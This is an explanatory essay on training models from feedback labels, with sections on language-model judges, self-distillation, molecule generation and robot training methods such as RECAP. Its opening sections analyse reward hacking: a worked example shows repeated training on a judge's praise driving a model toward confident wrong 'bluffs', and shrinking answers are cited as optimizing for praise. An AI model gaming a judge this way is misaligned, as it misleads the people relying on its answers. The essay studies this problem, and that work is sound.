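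The ideal result of the training is harder to reconcile with the claim. Write o for an answer to the question x, c⁺ for the positive comment, and p(c⁺|x,o) for the probability that the judge writes this comment about the answer. By Bayes' rule, a request for c⁺ gives each answer its original probability multiplied by p(c⁺|x,o), up to a constant. Equation 2 of the paper shows that this is also the solution of

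$$\max_{\pi}\; \operatorname{E}_{o \sim \pi}\!\left[\log p(c^+ \mid x, o)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_ref is the original model. This is penalized reward maximization with λ = 1, and the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of approving. An answer that is certain to earn the comment has a reward of 0, one that earns it half the time has −0.69, and one that earns it 5% of the time has −3.0. Nobody calculates these numbers, because the researchers can only ask the judge for comments and cannot read off their probabilities, but perfect training leads to the same model.

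If the judge approves of something for the wrong reason, the model will produce more of it. Suppose the original model gives a right answer 30% of the time, an obviously wrong one 68% of the time, and a bluff (a wrong answer that looks perfect) 2% of the time. The judge writes "Correct and clear" about 80% of the right answers, 5% of the obviously wrong ones and all of the bluffs, so about 29% of the original answers earn the comment. Asking the trained model for answers that earn this comment raises the share of right answers from 30% to 82%, but it also raises the share of bluffs from 2% to 7%.

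The usual limit on conditioning still applies, so the request can make any answer at most 1/0.29, or 3.4, times as common.

The online stage weakens this protection. If the requested comment stays the same and training is perfect, the rounds compound as they do with exponential weighting. The table counts the first stage as one round.

| Rounds | Right answers | Obviously wrong answers | Bluffs |
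|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30% | 68% | 2% |
| 1 | 82% | 12% | 7% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 62% | almost 0% | 38% |
| 20 | 15% | almost 0% | 85% |

Accuracy rises and then collapses, because the judge rates bluffs slightly higher than right answers. Actual training changes the model much less in each round, and varied requests would give different numbers, but the direction is the same.

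As evidence that their method avoids reward hacking, Luo and colleagues point out that GPT-5-nano scored the method's answers lower than GRPO's, although the two were about equally accurate. This shows that their method optimized less for the score, but not that GRPO exploited it, since GRPO's higher scores did not come with lower accuracy and may partly reflect clearer explanations. The shrinking answers, meanwhile, are an example of a model optimizing for praise in a way its designers did not want.

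Comments, unlike scores, let a user decide after training which one describes a good answer, because training never has to rank them. The user can also ask for qualities that no one had thought to score. The designer's judgement about value is then expressed in the request instead of the labels, but the labels still reflect the judge's view of what deserves each comment.

### Feedback as information about an attempt

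A program that divides by zero produces an error message. With a feedback-conditional policy, that message becomes a label for programs that crash in this way, and requesting it would produce more of them. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) write that feedback-conditioned policies use feedback as a goal, whereas their own method uses it as information about whether the model has achieved the goal stated in the task.

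The model first answers a question without feedback. It then rereads its own answer with the feedback in view, and the program compares the two sets of predictions. Each possible next token gets an advantage of

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where x is the question, f the feedback and y the answer. If the model gave a token a probability of 80% before seeing the feedback and 20% afterwards, the advantage is −1.39, and training makes that token less likely. In one example, the model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The model then lowers the probability of the few characters that extend the list to n and leaves most of the program alone. A reward would only have told it that the program was wrong.

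On recent problems from programming contests, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. It also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The tests run after each attempt are the judge here, but the model also acts as a judge, because it has to work out what the feedback implies. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with this method than with GRPO, apparently because it was not good enough at interpreting the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may also fail to learn from misleading feedback. For instance, if a faulty test rejects a correct program, the model may learn to "fix" the part that was right.

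*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It notes that feedback records the result of an action but does not specify a better action, so the model reassesses the action using the original task and the result.

Other methods use the feedback to prompt a second attempt. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model revise its answer after a critique, then train it to give the improved answer on the first try, without a critique. A separate reward sets how strongly they reinforce each revision. They also test a version that learns to predict the critiques as an additional task. Predicting critiques works only as a supplement to a reward. When Luo and colleagues trained a model only to predict their brief comments, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%.

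*MulFeRL* (2026) argues that verbal feedback "should not be optimized directly" because it is not a reward. The method gives feedback only after all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, and a separate checker decides whether the next attempts are better. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), one judge provides both the reward and the comment.

Keeping the comments separate from the check protects against misleading comments, since a revision that follows bad advice should fail the check. But it brings back the scalar reward that Luo and colleagues wanted to avoid, and the system is only as reliable as the checker. Good checkers exist for mathematics and code, but for creative writing, which Song and colleagues also tested, the reward is another judgement of quality.

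### Rewards chosen after training

Labels can also describe behaviour without judging it. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, trained a language model to write the formulas of drug-like molecules given up to 25 properties, such as weight and the number of certain chemical groups. A chemistry program measured the properties, and none of the labels marked a molecule as good or bad. The user supplies a reward function after training and can change it without retraining the model.

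If the user knows exactly which properties are best, conditioning on them is enough. This is how the earlier method SteerLM works. But a chemist may know only the trade-offs, for example how much of one property to give up for a gain in another. Peysakhovich and Berman therefore take a sample Y of property lists from real molecules and score each list y with the user's reward function. The program rescales these scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written r̂(y), and adjusts the prediction for each next token x:

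$$\log \pi(x) + \frac{\gamma}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \hat r(y)\,\bigl[\log \pi(x \mid y) - \log \pi(x)\bigr]$$

The probabilities also depend on the tokens so far, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a token has a probability of 20% without any request, 40% given a list with a rescaled score of 1, and 10% given a list with a score of −1. With γ = 2 and only these two lists, the adjustment multiplies the token's weight by 4. If the user reverses the reward function, the same model divides the weight by 4.

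Across 24 reward functions, this approach increased reward about as much as many steps of reinforcement learning did, while the molecules remained varied. Conditioning directly on the best list of properties did better on average but worse for four of the functions. In those cases, the best list combined a high value of one property with a low value of another that usually rises with it, and the training data contained few such molecules. Reinforcement learning sometimes exceeded the expected maximum by producing valid molecules very unlike any in the data. Peysakhovich and Berman say it is unclear whether to call this reward hacking or legitimate optimization.

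The designer has to write a reward function here, although a short one over measured properties is easier to write and to correct than one that covers every possible behaviour. The choice of properties limits what the user can reward. If a molecule damages the liver in a way that none of the 25 properties reflects, no reward function written afterwards can penalize that damage.

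## Labels from task outcomes in robots

Many robot tasks end in a state that a person can judge at a glance, such as a folded shirt or a full cup of coffee. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used such judgements to train a large model by conditioned imitation. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called RECAP, and the model, which shares the paper's name. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot's arms. It has about 5 billion parameters and was pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. RECAP conditions on the advantage of each action instead of the return of the whole run.

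### From a success label to a request for better actions

Once the model has learned a task from demonstrations, the developers improve it in rounds.

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control to correct mistakes.
2. A program converts each label into rewards.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the return-to-go from the images and the instruction. It spreads its prediction over 201 bins, and the program takes the average.
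4. The program uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each action.
5. Each action gets the text "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model trains on all the actions, good and bad, with this text as an extra input.
6. When the robot works, its prompt asks for a positive advantage.

The reward at step t of an attempt that ends at step T is

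$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where C_fail is a large constant. For successful attempts, the return-to-go is therefore minus the number of steps left. The advantage compares predictions 50 steps apart, which is about one second:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

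V(o) is the predicted return given the observation o. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 more steps, and one second later it predicts 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps further along than expected. If the robot instead fumbles and the prediction rises to 1,100, the advantage is −150.

This helps identify which action caused a failure. *π\*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's own account, gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it gripped the holder at the wrong angle much earlier. A good value function's estimate drops at the grip, so the grip gets the negative label. The method also reduces the effect of luck, since whatever happens after the first second affects the label only as an average.

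### How strongly the request selects

Write I for the label "better" and π_ref for the mix of people and earlier models that produced the data. The improved policy is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The exponent β is the guidance weight. At β = 1 the formula reduces to ordinary conditioning, and a larger β exaggerates the difference between better actions and typical ones. Suppose there are two possible actions, and one has a probability of 20% without a label and 40% given the label "better". The model takes that action 40% of the time at β = 1 and 64% of the time at β = 2. The developers leave out the label for 30% of the training examples so that the model learns the probabilities both with and without it, which lets them raise β without retraining.

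In theory, the improved policy earns at least as much reward as π_ref. This guarantee applies only to the reward defined above, which measures speed and labelled success.

The threshold and the guidance weight β together set the optimization pressure. If 40% of the actions in a situation count as better, conditioning with β = 1 can make an action at most 2.5 times as common there, by the same argument as for a quantilizer. With β = 2.5, the limit rises to 2.5^2.5, or about 10. If only 10% count as better, the limit is 10 with β = 1 and about 316 with β = 2.5. Amin and colleagues found that high guidance weights can cause overly aggressive motions. They rely mainly on the threshold, use β = 1 by default and suggest values between 1.5 and 2.5 where stronger guidance is useful.

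### Where people decide what counts as good

The success label contains most of the reward specification. Raters judge each attempt on several measures of quality, and the developers combine these judgments into a single label of success or failure. Making an espresso counts as a success if the robot completes every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee.

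Whoever chooses the failure penalty, C_fail, also decides how much extra time is worth taking to avoid a failure. Suppose a hurried way of folding takes 100 seconds and fails one time in ten, while a careful way takes 150 seconds and never fails. At 50 steps per second, the hurried way has an average return of −5,000 − 0.1 C_fail and the careful way has −7,500, so the hurried way has the higher return if C_fail is below 25,000.

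The developers also had to choose the threshold for "better." During later training, they usually set it so that about 40% of the robot's actions qualified. For T-shirts and shorts, where demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow robot, they allowed only about 10%. For pretraining, the paper's main text puts the threshold at the 30th percentile of the predicted values, but an appendix says that about 30% of the data should have a positive advantage. *SOP* (2026), which applies RECAP to several tasks at once, uses different thresholds because the tasks differ in length.

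Finally, Amin and colleagues label every human correction "positive", whatever the value function predicts. They say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. They also label every demonstration positive when they first train the model on a task.

### Results on laundry, coffee and boxes

The table compares the final robots with the same model after demonstrations alone.

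| Task | What counts as success | Practice attempts | Final success rate | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | 300 per round, no corrections | Above 90% | Up by about 50% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450, plus 287 with corrections | Below 90% | More than doubled |
| Double espresso | All steps within 200 seconds, no critical mistake | 414, plus 429 with corrections | Above 90% | More than doubled |
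| Cardboard boxes | Folded, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | 600 per round, plus 360 with corrections | About 90% for folding and labelling | About doubled after two rounds |

The failure rate also fell by about half on the espresso and varied laundry tasks. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and others assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

To compare conditioning with other ways of using the same information, Amin and colleagues trained two more models on the T-shirt data. One used a version of PPO, a policy-gradient method, which directly raises the probability of high-advantage actions. The other used weighted imitation, which copies high-advantage actions more strongly. RECAP achieved by far the most successes per hour. PPO was stable only with very small updates and barely improved on demonstrations. Weighted imitation succeeded fairly often but slowly.

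All three methods used advantages from a value function trained on people's success labels, so RECAP's lead does not come from needing less specification. The comparison also favors RECAP in one way, because PPO normally learns from fresh attempts by the current model, but here it had to learn from a fixed set of attempts.

Another test used success labels to try to change how a robot folded T-shirts. The developers laid out each shirt so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing down, and they counted only collar-up folds as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to practice without human corrections, but an appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the label alone.

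### What a success label leaves out

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, used success labels alone to train robots to set a table. The robots learned to put each item in the right place but often dropped the plates.

Failures also differ in ways the label doesn't record. In *Eq.Bot* (2026), two robots each placed an object successfully in seven of ten trials. On a finer scale from 0 to 1, one robot scored 0.45 in each of its three failures and the other scored 0.80. Even a score of 0.80 can mean either partial progress or a finished task with a collision.

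Demonstrations by people who handle plates gently partly make up for what success labels omit, but RECAP's time penalty favors faster actions even when slower ones are more careful. Suppose that in 100 recordings, a plate is set down gently 80 times, which takes three seconds, and dropped 20 times, which takes one. No plate breaks, so all 100 attempts count as successes. If the fastest 40 actions are labeled "better", they include all 20 drops, and asking the robot for "better" actions raises the share of drops from 20% to 50%. A guidance weight of 2 raises it to 80%. If only the fastest 10% are labeled "better", all of them are drops, so the robot always drops the plate.

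Expert corrections can counteract this. If experts take over 20 more times and set the plate down gently, those actions count as better even though they are slow, and at a guidance weight of 1 the robot drops the plate 33% of the time instead of 50%. This requires an expert to notice the problem in time and consider it worth interrupting the robot. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and do little for subtler behaviour. They used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts, because the robot was already almost as fast as the experts and was hard to correct.

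The developers could also add gentle handling to the definition of success, as they did with spilled coffee. But they would have to think of it first, and with a yes-or-no label, an attempt in which the robot dropped a plate would count as the same failure as one in which it never set the table.

### More detailed labels

Two successors from 2026 require more information from people. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's next model, which conditions on the length of each recording, a human quality score from 1 to 5, and human labels for segments that contain mistakes. In use, the developers request a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a duration shorter than about 85% of recordings. This single model matched the separate π\*0.6 models on their own tasks and achieved more successes per hour on varied laundry and boxes. Its training data included recordings of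 those models at work, so some of its skill came indirectly from their RECAP training. Without the descriptive labels, it did worse on all of these tasks.

Torne and colleagues let annotators name their own criteria and compare two recordings on each. For the task of putting toast on a plate, annotators made 1,477 comparisons under 41 labels. A reward model learns a separate score for each criterion, and the robot's model conditions on all the scores. Across the real tasks, this method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points.

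In a simulated task of sorting objects, the method succeeded 84% of the time. A version of RECAP's advantage conditioning succeeded 17% of the time, probably because the data contained few complete successes. With only comparisons of overall quality, the method still succeeded 79% of the time, so most of the gain came from comparing attempts rather than from using separate criteria. Separate criteria mattered more when the user changed the goal, since the same trained model could place a nut on either of two pegs, depending on the scores requested. People still have to choose which criteria to include and what scores to request.

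### Labels from pairs of images

Other successors try to make labels easier to produce or more accurate. Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *χ0*, object that RECAP subtracts one uncertain prediction from another, which amplifies the errors. Their network takes two images and directly predicts the progress between them, but it requires people to divide each task into stages.

*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and predicts the label itself. Its network takes two frames from a recording and outputs "positive" or "negative" without first estimating an advantage. Training this network requires no human ratings. A program picks two random frames from an ordinary demonstration and labels the pair positive if the second comes more than 30 frames after the first. The trained network then labels a mixed set of recordings, half of which contain deliberate mistakes and recoveries.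 ALIGN also feeds the label into every layer of the network that produces the movements, because a label in the prompt may have little effect on them.

| Method | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of the mixed recordings | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Labels in the style of π\*0.6 | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Labels in the style of χ0 | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Direct labels, in the prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
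| ALIGN | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so the uncertainty is large. On the key task, the 95% interval is 39% to 73% for ALIGN and 19% to 51% for the χ0-style labels. The π\*0.6-style version lacks RECAP's success labels, corrections and repeated practice, so the table compares labelling methods, not complete systems.

Wang and colleagues report that their labels agree with human annotations better than the alternatives do. But the annotators marked only the 20 or 30 frames after each deliberate mistake as bad, so labelling every frame good would probably have scored even higher. A test on opening a wardrobe door is more informative. Plain imitation of all the recordings succeeded in 34% of 50 attempts, and ALIGN succeeded in 86%. Deleting the 5.7% of frames that ALIGN's network labelled negative and imitating the rest succeeded in 76%.

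ALIGN reduces the work of labelling, but it assumes that later frames of an ordinary demonstration are closer to the goal. People therefore specify the goal by choosing which recordings count as ordinary. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels measure progress, not the quality of an action. A dropped plate that lands in the right place looks like progress, and the network never trains on labelled failures that could correct this.

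*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption by having people judge whether a task progressed, regressed or stayed the same between two moments. A network learns from these judgements and labels the remaining recordings. The method uses the labels to weight imitation rather than condition it, and its robot folded towels with a 99.4% success rate. Using a network takes fewer human judgements than labelling everything by hand, but the network extends whatever standard the annotators applied.

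An AI model can also compare the images, using a standard written into its prompt. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) prompts the model to choose the image closer to completing the task and to ignore changes in appearance that don't affect the task. The prompt also says not to treat elapsed time alone as evidence of progress, although ALIGN's training labels do so. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds a rule that any visible collision counts as regression. If a robot bumps a cup on its way to the right place, the model should mark the movement as bad under the second prompt but could count it as progress under the first.
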